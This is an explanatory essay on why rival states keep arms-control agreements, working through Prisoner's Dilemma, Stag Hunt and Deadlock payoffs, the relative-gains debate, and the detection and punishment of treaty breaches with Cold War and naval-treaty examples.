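# When rival powers keep arms-control agreements: gains from cooperation, penalties for defection and the shadow of the future

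## Rival states, arms control and the games used to describe them

In arms control, states that might fight each other arrange to limit their weapons or what they do with them. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the field its standard definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They included "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" meant to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to lower the political and economic cost of being ready for it. This broad definition requires neither a treaty nor fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period in *Operations Research*, also left open whether the level of armament would fall. Robert Bowie more plainly described arms control as agreements among several powers to regulate some part of their military capability, a formula Michael Krepon revived in *Defining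 Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Agreements of this kind are the ones that need explaining, because a party can break them.

Arms-control agreements between rivals need explaining because the parties are adversaries and nobody makes them comply. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Relations were tense, and the Soviet Union was then violating an earlier treaty on missile defence. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) compare this case with agreements from calmer years, such as the first strategic arms accord (SALT I) of 1972, and conclude that good relations are not a precondition. They argue that trust is not a precondition either, since states often negotiate without believing that the other side will comply in the end. But states do need to judge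 that the other side also sees a benefit.

When Schelling and Halperin wrote, it was not obvious that enemies could share a benefit in military matters. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in late-1950s America, claiming common interests with the Soviet Union came close to sounding "soft on Communism". The argument that won people over was based on nuclear weapons. If both sides can lose a war, meaning that each would have preferred some other outcome to fighting it, then each has a stake in how the other arms itself.

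### Anarchy and self-help

Unlike a company that breaks a contract, a state that breaks a treaty faces no court with the power to compel it, because no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces all take place under anarchy, so anarchy alone cannot explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others.

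According to neorealism, anarchy implies self-help, meaning that each state must look after its own security because it cannot count on anyone else to do so. Neorealists hold that states' behaviour follows mainly from anarchy and the distribution of power, especially the number of great powers. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known proponent, argued that even nuclear weapons did not change this structure. They changed how some states provide for their security, but states still have to provide for it themselves.

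Other theories focus on conditions inside the state. Jervis names Kant, Marx and Woodrow Wilson as thinkers who traced war to particular kinds of states. He judged that the arms control successes of the Gorbachev years owed more to change within the Soviet Union than to shifts in the balance of power. Neorealists have to answer that judgement when they explain those years. Neorealism still allows for agreements, but it implies that a state will keep one only while doing so serves its own interest. Game theory offers a way to work out when that is.

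### Why both sides arm: the Prisoner's Dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the game most often used to describe arms races, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two prisoners are held in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

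Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep to a limit on arms ("cooperate") or break it ("defect"). The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers represent how much a state values each outcome, all things considered, not amounts of missiles or money. By convention, T is the temptation payoff for arming while the rival holds back, here 5. R, the reward for mutual restraint, is 3. P, the payoff when both arm, is 1. S, the "sucker's" payoff for holding back while the rival arms, is 0. Game theorists call P the "punishment", which is confusing here because P is different from the penalty a state suffers for cheating.

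If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. A does better to arm in both cases, so it does not need to predict B's choice or know how B values the outcomes. The same reasoning applies to B, so both arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

If the two governments only sign a promise to hold back, the payoffs in the table don't change, because each still gets 5 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while the other keeps to it. A court that took 3 units from any state that armed would change them. Arming would then yield 2 instead of 5 against a restrained rival, and −2 instead of 1 against an armed one. Holding back would still yield 3 and 0 in those cases, so both states would hold back. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect. Under anarchy no such court exists, so the states themselves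 have to provide any substitute for the fine.

In a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters (T > R > P > S). If T fell from 5 to 3.1, both sides would still arm. The two states don't have to value the outcomes equally or on a common scale, as long as each ranks the four outcomes in this order. The sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter when the same states face the same choice repeatedly, which is closer to the situation of two governments setting their military budgets every year.

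### When the game is a different one

Some arms races are Stag Hunts rather than Prisoner's Dilemmas, because each side prefers mutual restraint even to arming alone. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places, while any one of them could leave to chase a rabbit. With R=5, T=3, P=1 and S=0, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint will hold back too, because it gets 5 rather than 3. If it expects its rival to arm, it will arm as well, because it gets 1 rather than 0. When it is unsure, holding back has the higher expected payoff if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above one in three.

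The nuclear arms race may have been of this type. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) tested the usual Prisoner's Dilemma model against a survey of the US Senate, answers from stand-ins for the Soviet elite, and both governments' public declarations. In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), Plous added estimates from Australian and Israeli legislators and concluded that a different pattern fitted better. In this pattern, each superpower most preferred mutual reductions and most feared disarming while the other armed, but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. Two states in a Stag Hunt will both arm if each is convinced that the other is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

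The evidence is weak because politicians have good reason to tell a surveyor that they favour mutual reductions, and neither stand-ins nor foreign legislators can report what Soviet leaders wanted. The distinction still matters because it changes the remedy. States in a Stag Hunt need reassurance more than threats, so Plous proposed a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives.

In Deadlock there is nothing to agree on, because at least one side prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. One such preference order is T > P > R > S. Oye gives the example of two superpowers that would both rather race than accept limits. Missile defence may be a one-sided case. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited such defences, and Egel and Vaynman describe how it then worked to keep them out of later negotiations. If that reflects a settled preference for a world in which both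 countries may build defences over one in which neither may, better treaty drafting will not produce a limit. A Deadlock lasts only as long as the preference behind it, however, and Egel and Vaynman want Washington to reconsider.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Arm | Arm |
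| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Arm |
| Deadlock (one form) | T > P > R > S | Arm | Arm |

A Prisoner's Dilemma and a Deadlock look the same from outside because both sides arm in each. Oye therefore repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees conflict should check for Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Cooperation calls for a similar check. Sometimes states hold back because they have no wish to do otherwise, which Oye calls Harmony, and then an agreement has nothing to achieve. A treaty that both sides kept for decades may have banned only what neither wanted to build. Compliance supports a theory of cooperation only if at least one party had some reason to break the agreement, whether temptation or fear.

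### Where the three conditions come from

Oye's essay opened a 1985 symposium on cooperation in both security and economic affairs. Oye named three circumstances that make cooperation more or less likely: the structure of the payoffs, the "shadow of the future" (the weight that expected later dealings have in today's choice) and the number of players. Oye meant each both as an explanation and as something that states could try to change. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) closed the symposium with *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, which used the same list under slightly different names and made some additions. They argued that how well reciprocity works depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions within which states negotiate. They also held that perceptions always matter and often decide the outcome, a point that Plous's surveys illustrate.

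With only two superpowers, the number of players is fixed, so only the payoffs and the shadow of the future can vary. Oye describes the payoffs by two differences. R minus P, the gain from cooperation, is 2 in the table above, and T minus S is 5. When the game repeats, cooperation becomes more likely as R minus P grows and as T minus S shrinks. But T minus S combines the cheater's temptation with the victim's loss, and a state can change either one separately. The ways Oye mentions to make cheating less rewarding include publicising an agreement, which raises the penalty for breaking it, and stationing troops on an ally's frontier, so that a state would endanger them by breaking its promise. A government that commits itself with troops in this way, however, exposes itself to exploitation by the ally.

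Taking the payoffs apart in this way gives three conditions for an agreement to last:

1. Each state must be enough better off under mutual restraint than under mutual arming (the gain from cooperation).
2. A state that breaks the agreement must expect to lose enough because it broke it (the penalty for defection).
3. Both must expect to go on dealing with each other for long enough, and care enough about those dealings, for later losses to weigh against an immediate advantage (the shadow of the future).

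The conditions depend on one another. Suppose B cheats once and A responds by arming from then on. B gets 5 units instead of 3 in the first period, a gain of 2, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss of 2 each time. The penalty is the loss of the gain from cooperation, so it can deter B only if there are later periods and B cares about them. How much B has to care can be expressed as a single number, the discount factor.

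When B cheats, A loses P minus S, because it gets 0 in that period instead of the 1 it would have got by arming. This loss is separate from the penalty B faces for defecting. If the weapon did more harm, so that S fell from 0 to −10, but A could still respond exactly as before, B's temptation and penalty would not change. A's loss from being cheated would rise from 1 to 11, giving it much more reason to refuse the deal in the first place. In the Stag Hunt, the same change raises the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from about 33 per cent to about 85 per cent. A stronger threat of punishment would not undo the harm of being cheated, but defensive forces or a warning early enough to act on might limit it.

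An agreement can meet all three conditions for lasting and still be unjust or unwise. Two powers can faithfully keep a bargain that harms a third. During the Cold War, critics of arms control worried that if neither superpower could gain by striking first, American threats to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons would lose their force. Their concern was how a stable arrangement would affect the allies, not whether either side would cheat. Jervis thought the worry was exaggerated, because any fighting in Europe could have escalated beyond either side's control. An agreement that lasts can also fail the test of wisdom that Donald Brennan, another of the field's founders, proposed in 1961, which was that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policies by more than the risk the control measures add.

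## Gains from cooperation, absolute and relative

A state's gain from cooperation, R minus P, is 2 with the payoffs used so far. P is the payoff from the arms race that would take place without the agreement, and conditions in that race may be quite different from those at present. A government whose military budget stays level under a treaty still gains if the budget would otherwise have doubled.

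The gains from arms control are mainly money saved on weapons, a lower risk of war or accident, and predictability about the rival's forces. Schelling and Halperin's aims covered the first two. On predictability, Nelson (2018) observes in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that policy-makers have tried for decades to reduce uncertainty through arms control, and that the same uncertainty affects the people doing the work.

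Suppose an agreement saves a state 0.6 units a year on weapons. It also lowers the yearly chance of war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a war would cost the state 100 units, so the lower risk is worth 1 unit a year. Knowing roughly what the rival will deploy is worth another 0.4, because the general staff can plan against a likely force instead of the worst one it can imagine. Together these make up the gain of 2. (Some of the value of predictability is itself money saved, so an honest estimate would have to avoid counting it twice.)

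These figures are invented, and real governments can't calculate theirs precisely, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A government that thinks the treaty leaves the risk unchanged will count a gain of only 1, while its rival may count a gain of 2 from the same treaty. The two sides can also value the benefits differently, as they did with economic relief for the Soviet Union in the late 1980s.

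Because the gain depends on beliefs, a state can sometimes increase it by persuasion. Oye mentions that American negotiators at the SALT I talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack while both can retaliate. A government that accepts this idea has more reason to want limits on missile defences, including its own.

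### When there is no gain

In Deadlock the gain from cooperation is negative. With T=5, P=3, R=1 and S=0, the state gets 2 units less from mutual restraint than from mutual arming. If such a state were in an agreement, its rival's threat to resume arming in response to cheating would not deter it, because mutual arming would give it 3 units a period instead of 1. Patience does not help either, because the more the state cares about the future, the more it minds the later periods in which restraint leaves it 2 units worse off.

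A fine of 10 units would deter the state from cheating once it had signed, since cheating on a restrained rival would yield −5 instead of 5. But a state that foresees the fine will not sign. Staying out and arming gives it 3 if the rival arms and 5 if the rival doesn't, and either is better than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint. So while these preferences last, no penalty and no amount of patience can produce a voluntary agreement on mutual restraint.

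The rival can try to change the payoffs. It might threaten sanctions that would take 3 units from a state that refuses to sign, which would bring P down to 0, but an agreement reached that way is hardly voluntary. If only A is in Deadlock, B could instead offer a trade concession worth 2.5 units to A, which would raise A's payoff from restraint to 3.5. Oye calls this issue linkage and describes it as combining dissimilar games. B will offer the concession only if the limit on arms is worth more to it than what it gives up, and if both states are in Deadlock, neither has any reason to make such an offer.

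### The preferences behind past arms races

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, asked what a state can do to slow an arms race when it may not know which game its rival is playing. To limit the number of cases, they classified each state's preferences separately. The game between two states combines their preferences, so one state may have those of a Prisoner's Dilemma while the other has those of Deadlock. They left out Chicken, in which each side would rather give way than have both persist (T > R > S > P). Because continued arming by both sides is the worst outcome for each in Chicken, they judged the game too unstable to describe a lasting arms race. They added that some of the excluded patterns can still lead to arms races when states have imperfect information.

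Downs and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one round. Wagner had argued that a model should let each player respond to the other's move within the game. They answered that if a state can respond after a week, the analyst can treat the arms race as one game a week. A round is then the time a state needs to notice its rival's move and respond.

This classification of preferences helps explain why an observer can rarely tell a Deadlock from a Prisoner's Dilemma by watching two states arm. Each state can have one of three patterns of preferences (Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Deadlock), which makes six possible pairings. All six can produce mutual arming, since even a state with Stag Hunt preferences arms when it expects its rival to. Both states would gain from mutual restraint only in the three pairings where neither has Deadlock preferences.

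Governments' statements about their preferences are not much better evidence. A state in Deadlock may praise disarmament to please voters or allies, and a state that badly wants an agreement may pretend to be indifferent to get better terms. A better test is to offer a deal that removes most of the fear of being cheated, such as one with thorough inspection. A state that arms mainly from fear should be interested, while one that prefers the arms race should find a reason to decline. A refusal is still ambiguous, because the state may distrust the inspectors or hope for a better offer.

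Downs and colleagues compared three strategies for reducing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. They considered four sources of uncertainty that complicate these strategies: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

A state that takes unilateral action restrains itself, or makes its forces less threatening, without first securing anything in return. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, but it allows for one-sided steps meant to prompt a response. Such steps suit a rival with Stag Hunt preferences, which arms only out of fear. A rival with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences will take the 5 units and keep arming unless it expects this to end the other state's restraint. A rival with Deadlock preferences will arm whether or not the other state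 shows restraint.

The rival also has to understand the gesture as it was meant. Belgium's neutrality closed an invasion route into France near Paris. Downs and colleagues quote the British foreign minister Palmerston, who thought France should see in it "the most signal and unequivocal proofs of the pacific spirit" of the other powers. That he spelled this out suggests he did not expect the French to take it for granted.

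Buying defensive weapons is another unilateral measure. Oye, following Jervis, points out that it lowers what the buyer could gain by a surprise attack and so eases the rival's fear. Whether it also slows the race is less clear, as Downs and colleagues show with some simple economics. Suppose one side's new defences make each of the other side's weapons 10 per cent less effective. Any given military effect now costs the other side about 10 per cent more, and it needs about 10 per cent more weapons to achieve it. The outcome depends on how strongly its demand for military effect responds to the price:

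- If demand falls by 10 per cent, the number of weapons stays about the same.
- If demand falls by only 5 per cent, the other side builds about 5 per cent more weapons.
- If demand falls by 15 per cent, it builds about 5 per cent fewer.

A purely defensive step can therefore speed up the rival's building even when the rival understands it perfectly.

In tacit bargaining, each side adjusts its arms building to the other's without a formal agreement. This can work between states with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, because each makes its restraint conditional on the other's. But each has to see what the other is doing and interpret it correctly. Downs and colleagues cite Richard Cobden, who argued that British alarms over French shipbuilding during the mid-nineteenth-century naval race had little basis. They also cite Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's study of Soviet missile policy, which describes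 how Soviet leaders exaggerated their long-range missile force in the late 1950s, the kind of bluff that leads a rival who believes it to build up in response to missiles that don't exist.

Problems of control arise when a government's own organisations do not carry out its policy. Downs and colleagues cite Graham Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy had wanted American missiles out of Turkey and found during the crisis that they were still there. They note that later research challenges this account. If it is right, the Soviet Union could have thought Kennedy was deliberately keeping the missiles in Turkey when he believed he had already reversed that policy.

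Negotiation lets the parties define what counts as a violation, which reduces problems of interpretation, but it also gives both a reason to misstate what they want and what they have. The record of negotiated limits is mixed. Argentina and Chile, whose naval race began around 1890, agreed to limit their fleets in 1902. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3 at the Washington conference of 1921–22. Russia proposed a freeze on armaments at the Hague conference of 1899, but the powers did not agree to one. German delegates opposed it openly, which looks more like Deadlock than a failure to communicate.

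Downs and colleagues took their examples from arms races that did not result in war, using lists by Samuel Huntington and Paul Kennedy. Their cases can show how a strategy works or goes wrong, but not how often it succeeds, because they exclude races that ended in war. Which races belong in that excluded group is also debatable, since Huntington's list includes the Anglo-German race of 1898–1912, and the two countries were at war two years later.

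### Whether states ask who gains more

So far, each state has considered only its own payoff. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that states under anarchy cannot safely do so. He was responding to writers such as Axelrod and Keohane, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation difficult but argued that states can often achieve it. Grieco thought they had misunderstood the difficulty. A state fears being cheated, but it must also consider that a partner may gain more than it does from an agreement that both keep, and may one day use that advantage against it. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists". According to passages from the article that Lieshout (1992) quotes in *Neo-institutional realism*, a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large gains if it believes its partner is gaining relatively more.

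A simple way to express the objection is to subtract k times the rival's payoff from a state's own. The payoffs must then measure only what each state gets, without comparison to its rival. Earlier they covered everything the state cared about, which would already include its relative position. The two states' payoffs must also be on a common scale, which the plain Prisoner's Dilemma did not require.

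Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3k to each state and mutual arming is worth 1 − k. The gain from cooperation is the difference, 2(1 − k). It falls from 2 when k is 0 to 1 when k is 0.5, and disappears when k is 1, where a state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. When k is above 1, the game becomes a Deadlock.

| k | T | R | P | S | Gain from cooperation (R − P) | Extra payoff from cheating (T − R) | Cost of being cheated (P − S) |
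|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The temptation to cheat and the harm from being cheated may matter as much as the gain from cooperation. When a state counts its rival's loss as a benefit, cheating becomes more attractive and being cheated hurts more, so the state must care more about the future to keep the deal.

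Grieco's own, slightly different formula takes a state's payoff and subtracts a coefficient, here called g, times the amount by which its rival's payoff exceeds its own. If both get 3, there is no gap to subtract, so the gain from mutual restraint remains 2 however large g is. The two formulas rank outcomes the same way when k equals g/(1 + g), so g = 1 is equivalent to k = 0.5 and g = 9 to k = 0.9. Because k stays below 1 for any finite g, Grieco's formula never turns an equal bargain into a Deadlock, although a large g makes the gain small compared with the temptation to cheat.

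Unequal bargains are more vulnerable because a state will want an agreement only if its own gain is larger than k times its rival's. Suppose A gains 2 from mutual restraint and B gains 5. With k at 0.5, the agreement is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 to A, so A refuses it, though it would have accepted a bargain that gave each side 2. If the negotiators can change the terms so that A gains 3 and B gains 4, the agreement is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to A, and A signs. Concern about relative gains thus gives governments a reason to bargain hard over ratios like the one settled at Washington, as well as a reason to reject an agreement.

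Lieshout found that Grieco's formula is also more lenient than his verbal argument. Suppose a state expects 25 units from an arrangement and its partner expects 60. According to the verbal argument, the state should refuse because its partner gains 35 more. But with a coefficient of 0.7, the formula gives the arrangement a value of 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state joins. Lieshout also complained that Grieco ignored what would happen without the arrangement. A state may resent an ally that profits far more from their alliance and still join it if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Two superpowers have no common enemy of that kind, but the risk of a war that neither wants could give them a similar reason to accept unequal gains.

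### How far the objection holds for two armed rivals

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains but argued that this matters much less than realists supposed when there are more than two competitors. Suppose each of three states values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times the average payoff of the other two. If A and B make an agreement that brings each of them 2 units and C nothing, A's rivals gain 1 unit on average, so the agreement is worth 2 − k to A. Even when k is 1, it is still worth 1 unit. A loses no ground to B and pulls ahead of C, whereas if A stayed out, others would make such deals without it.

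This depends on C gaining nothing. If A and B reduce the risk of a war that would also have harmed C, C may gain 2 units without giving up any weapons, and A's gain falls back to 2(1 − k). A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, makes the related objection that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods among several states.

Snidal also argued that relative gains have much less effect if the original game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt with R=5, T=3, P=1 and S=0, a state that subtracts k times its rival's payoff values mutual restraint at 5 − 5k and arming alone at 3, so it prefers mutual restraint as long as k is below 0.4. If R is 10, the limit rises to 0.7, so states can prefer mutual restraint despite a good deal of rivalry when the common benefit is large. Above these limits, the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Snidal conceded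 that between two states, relative gains do impede cooperation and are a good reason to treat anarchy as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 1991 the political scientist Robert Powell took another approach and asked why a state should care about relative gains at all. In his model states want only to do well for themselves, but one that falls behind may later face an attack. Their concern with relative gains therefore comes from their situation and not from a taste for being ahead. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, recommends the article and compares its method with the way economists study firms under competition and monopoly, which does not require them to suppose that a monopolist is greedier than a baker with many competitors.

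On this view, a state's advantage matters if the state can turn it into force at an acceptable cost. Powell (1996) later tied the danger of war to the mismatch between what states have and what they could expect to win by fighting. Suppose A and B equally share something worth 100. A war would on average leave A with 55 but cost it 20, for a net 35, so A prefers the 50 it already has. If an agreement would strengthen A so much that a war would leave it with 75, or 55 after the same cost, A would gain by attacking, and B has good reason to refuse the agreement. But if the war would cost A 60, A would end up with only 15, and B can tolerate the same shift in power.

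For two armed rivals, Powell's reply is better than Snidal's. Snidal himself says that his argument from numbers applies to them only if other powers matter enough to count as competitors. Powell's argument applies without that condition, but its answer depends on the weapon. If both rivals have nuclear forces that would survive an attack, a few hundred extra missiles on one side hardly change how destructive a war would be, so a somewhat unequal limit should be tolerable. Grieco's objection still fully applies to an agreement that would help one side destroy the other's missiles on the ground. A state can also exploit an advantage through threats, without fighting, so rivals may worry about differences too small to matter much in a war.

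How much a state worries about relative gains also depends on what the gain consists of. A rival can spend money saved under one agreement on weapons the agreement does not cover, and it may learn from inspections where to aim. It cannot so easily use a lower risk of accidental war against its partner. In the earlier example, money and predictability made up 1 unit of the gain and the lower risk of war made up the other. If a state worries about relative gains only in money and predictability, its gain is 1 × (1 − k) + 1, or 2 − k. At k = 1 the agreement is still worth 1 unit to that state, provided it believes the agreement makes war less likely.

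## Penalties for defection: detection, retaliation and their limits

A state that gains from mutual restraint may still cheat unless it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose state B secretly builds missiles that its agreement with state A forbids. B will suffer for this only if A discovers the missiles, establishes that B's government is responsible and judges the breach serious enough to warrant a response. A must then respond in time and in a way that hurts B, and it must be willing to do so even though most responses also hurt A somewhat.

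### From the breach to the response

Governments can miss a breach altogether. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point to the limits on warships that the naval powers accepted at Washington in 1922. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. According to Robert Kaufman, whose history of the period they use, the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations. (They also cite the battleship Yamato, a weaker example, since Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.)

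A government that discovers a hostile act may not know who ordered it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Jervis notes that a local officer did this against Moscow's wishes. Retaliation against the Soviet leaders would have punished them for a decision they had not made.

The two sides may also disagree about whether an act is a breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required each country to place certain large radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, report that some observers thought the lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes regard Krasnoyarsk as a clear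 violation but consider the other Soviet breaches that Washington alleged each year open to dispute. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during construction, despite a promise in SALT I not to conceal weapons deliberately.

Even when a breach is clear, a rival may have too little time to respond. A battleship took years to build, so a rival that learned of one under construction could still respond, but an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers much faster.

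Finally, a government may know of a breach and do nothing. Kaufman found that domestic politics kept the United States from responding effectively to the Japanese violations it knew about or suspected. Oye adds that a government may find it easier to win support at home for one unvarying policy than for a policy that changes with the rival's behaviour. Arms suppliers and defence planners, for example, tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has shown restraint. But a threat to build a weapon deters cheating only if it is conditional, because the rival loses nothing extra by cheating if the weapon will be built anyway.

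Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of discovering a breach by B. If A discovers it, A has a 90 per cent chance of tracing it to B's government, then an 80 per cent chance of judging it serious, an 80 per cent chance of having an effective response ready in time and a 70 per cent chance of carrying it out. Multiplying the five chances gives only a 36 per cent chance that A punishes B for the breach. If any one of them is zero, so is the product, which is why even a perfect satellite system will not deter B if B is sure that A won't act.

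### How large the loss must be

Let p be the chance that, after all these steps, B is penalized for a breach, and let L be the size of the loss. For simplicity, the whole loss is assumed to fall in the same period as the breach. B gains nothing overall by cheating if p × L is at least T − R, the extra 2 units that B gets by cheating a restrained rival.

If B has only a 25 per cent chance of being penalised for cheating, the penalty must be at least 8 units to cancel the expected gain. With a penalty of 8, cheating would get B 5 units three times in four and −3 one time in four, which averages 3, the same as keeping the deal.

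So far, A punishes B only for cheating. But an inspector may mistake a civilian rocket for a banned missile, and A may then punish an honest B. If f is the chance of such a false alarm in any period, an honest B loses f × L on average. Cheating raises B's chance of punishment only from f to p, so the condition becomes (p − f) × L ≥ 2. The last two columns of the table assume a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods.

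| Cheater's chance of paying | Loss needed without false alarms | Loss needed with 5 per cent false alarms | Honest party's average payoff with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 per cent | 4 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 25 per cent | 8 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 per cent | 20 | 40 | 1 |

In the bottom row, a party that never cheats gets 1 unit on average, no more than it would get from mutual arming. With these payoffs, an agreement is worth keeping only if the chance of a false alarm is less than half the chance of catching and punishing a real breach. A heavy penalty is therefore a poor substitute for good detection. A could protect an honest B by demanding stronger evidence before acting, but more real breaches would then go unpunished.

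### Ways to make a cheater pay

A's most obvious response is to resume the arms competition. B then loses 2 units a period, so A needs at least four periods to impose a loss of 8. (In repeated play, B may also collect its 5 units more than once if A is slow to notice the breach.) The threat is fairly believable, because once B is arming, A does better to arm too. But A also gives up its own gain from cooperation for as long as the punishment lasts, so it may be tempted to forgive B early. If B expects to be forgiven after one period, it expects to lose only 2 units instead of 8.

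A can also impose sanctions in another field. In Oye's example, a threat to a government's trade, which continues year after year, could discourage it from devaluing its currency once at the expense of other states' reserves. Linking issues this way can make a cheater lose more than it would from the arms competition alone. Downs and colleagues point out that this loss must at least match the cheater's gain but need not match the harm to the victim. Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments can rely on such sanctions, which they describe as costly, hard to organise and of uncertain effect.

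Damage to a cheater's reputation burdens the victim less than retaliation does, since other governments inflict much of it by becoming warier. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty increases this damage. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence without the ABM Treaty, they expect that the United States would have made some suitable military or political move. If it had built one in violation of the treaty, they expect a hostile reaction in every field and lasting damage to cooperation. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, a milder breach, did not have such an effect, and the two countries signed the 1987 missile treaty while they were still disputing it. A single radar is much less alarming than a nationwide defence, so this does not refute their prediction, but it suggests that governments will overlook a damaged reputation when they want an agreement enough.

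Force can destroy a forbidden weapon as well as punish the state that built it. It works best before the weapon is ready, when A may still be unsure that a breach has occurred. Against a nuclear power, using force may harm A far more than the breach did. Jervis observes that others are most likely to believe a threat when the state making it can carry it out without losing too much. Coe and Vaynman use this idea in a proof in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Once A has caught B, A can credibly threaten only the response it would then prefer. If A would rather live with an arms race than fight, a threat of war adds nothing to B's expected loss.

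### Whether good compliance makes penalties unnecessary

States seldom punish one another for breaking treaties, yet they seem to keep most of them. Chayes and Chayes, along with other scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the "managerial school," conclude that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues object that states choose which treaties to sign, and that a state can comply perfectly with treaties that ask little of it.

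George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. By this measure, they judge most Cold War arms agreements shallow. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

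A model of trade shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries would each set tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each country needs to threaten to suspend it for only two periods after a violation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to abandon the treaty for ever can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent a period, but the reasoning applies to any agreement in which the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

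Downs and colleagues admit that some deep arms treaties had no provisions for enforcement. The 1991 strategic arms treaty (START), for example, cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent. But Downs and colleagues question how deep these treaties were, because they measure depth against what the parties would have done without a treaty, and the Soviet political system was disappearing. That doubt is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test, since they can explain any deep treaty without penalties by saying that the parties no longer wanted the weapons.

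Chayes and Chayes had published their case three years earlier, and parts of it answer this critique. They see nothing suspicious in states signing treaties that suit them. Negotiators spend years shaping a treaty around the parties' interests, and frequent violations are a sign of a bad bargain. A loose first agreement may also lead to a stricter one later. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it largely by routine, because weighing its pros and cons again each time would take effort that governments prefer to spend elsewhere. States that fall short often do so because the text was unclear or they lacked the means to comply. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, some of its successor states may not have had the money or expertise to destroy weapons as START required. The remedies in such cases are clearer rules, consultation and technical help.

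They do not claim to have measured how often states comply, and they doubt that anyone could. They ask, for example, how one should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against all the years in which it respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

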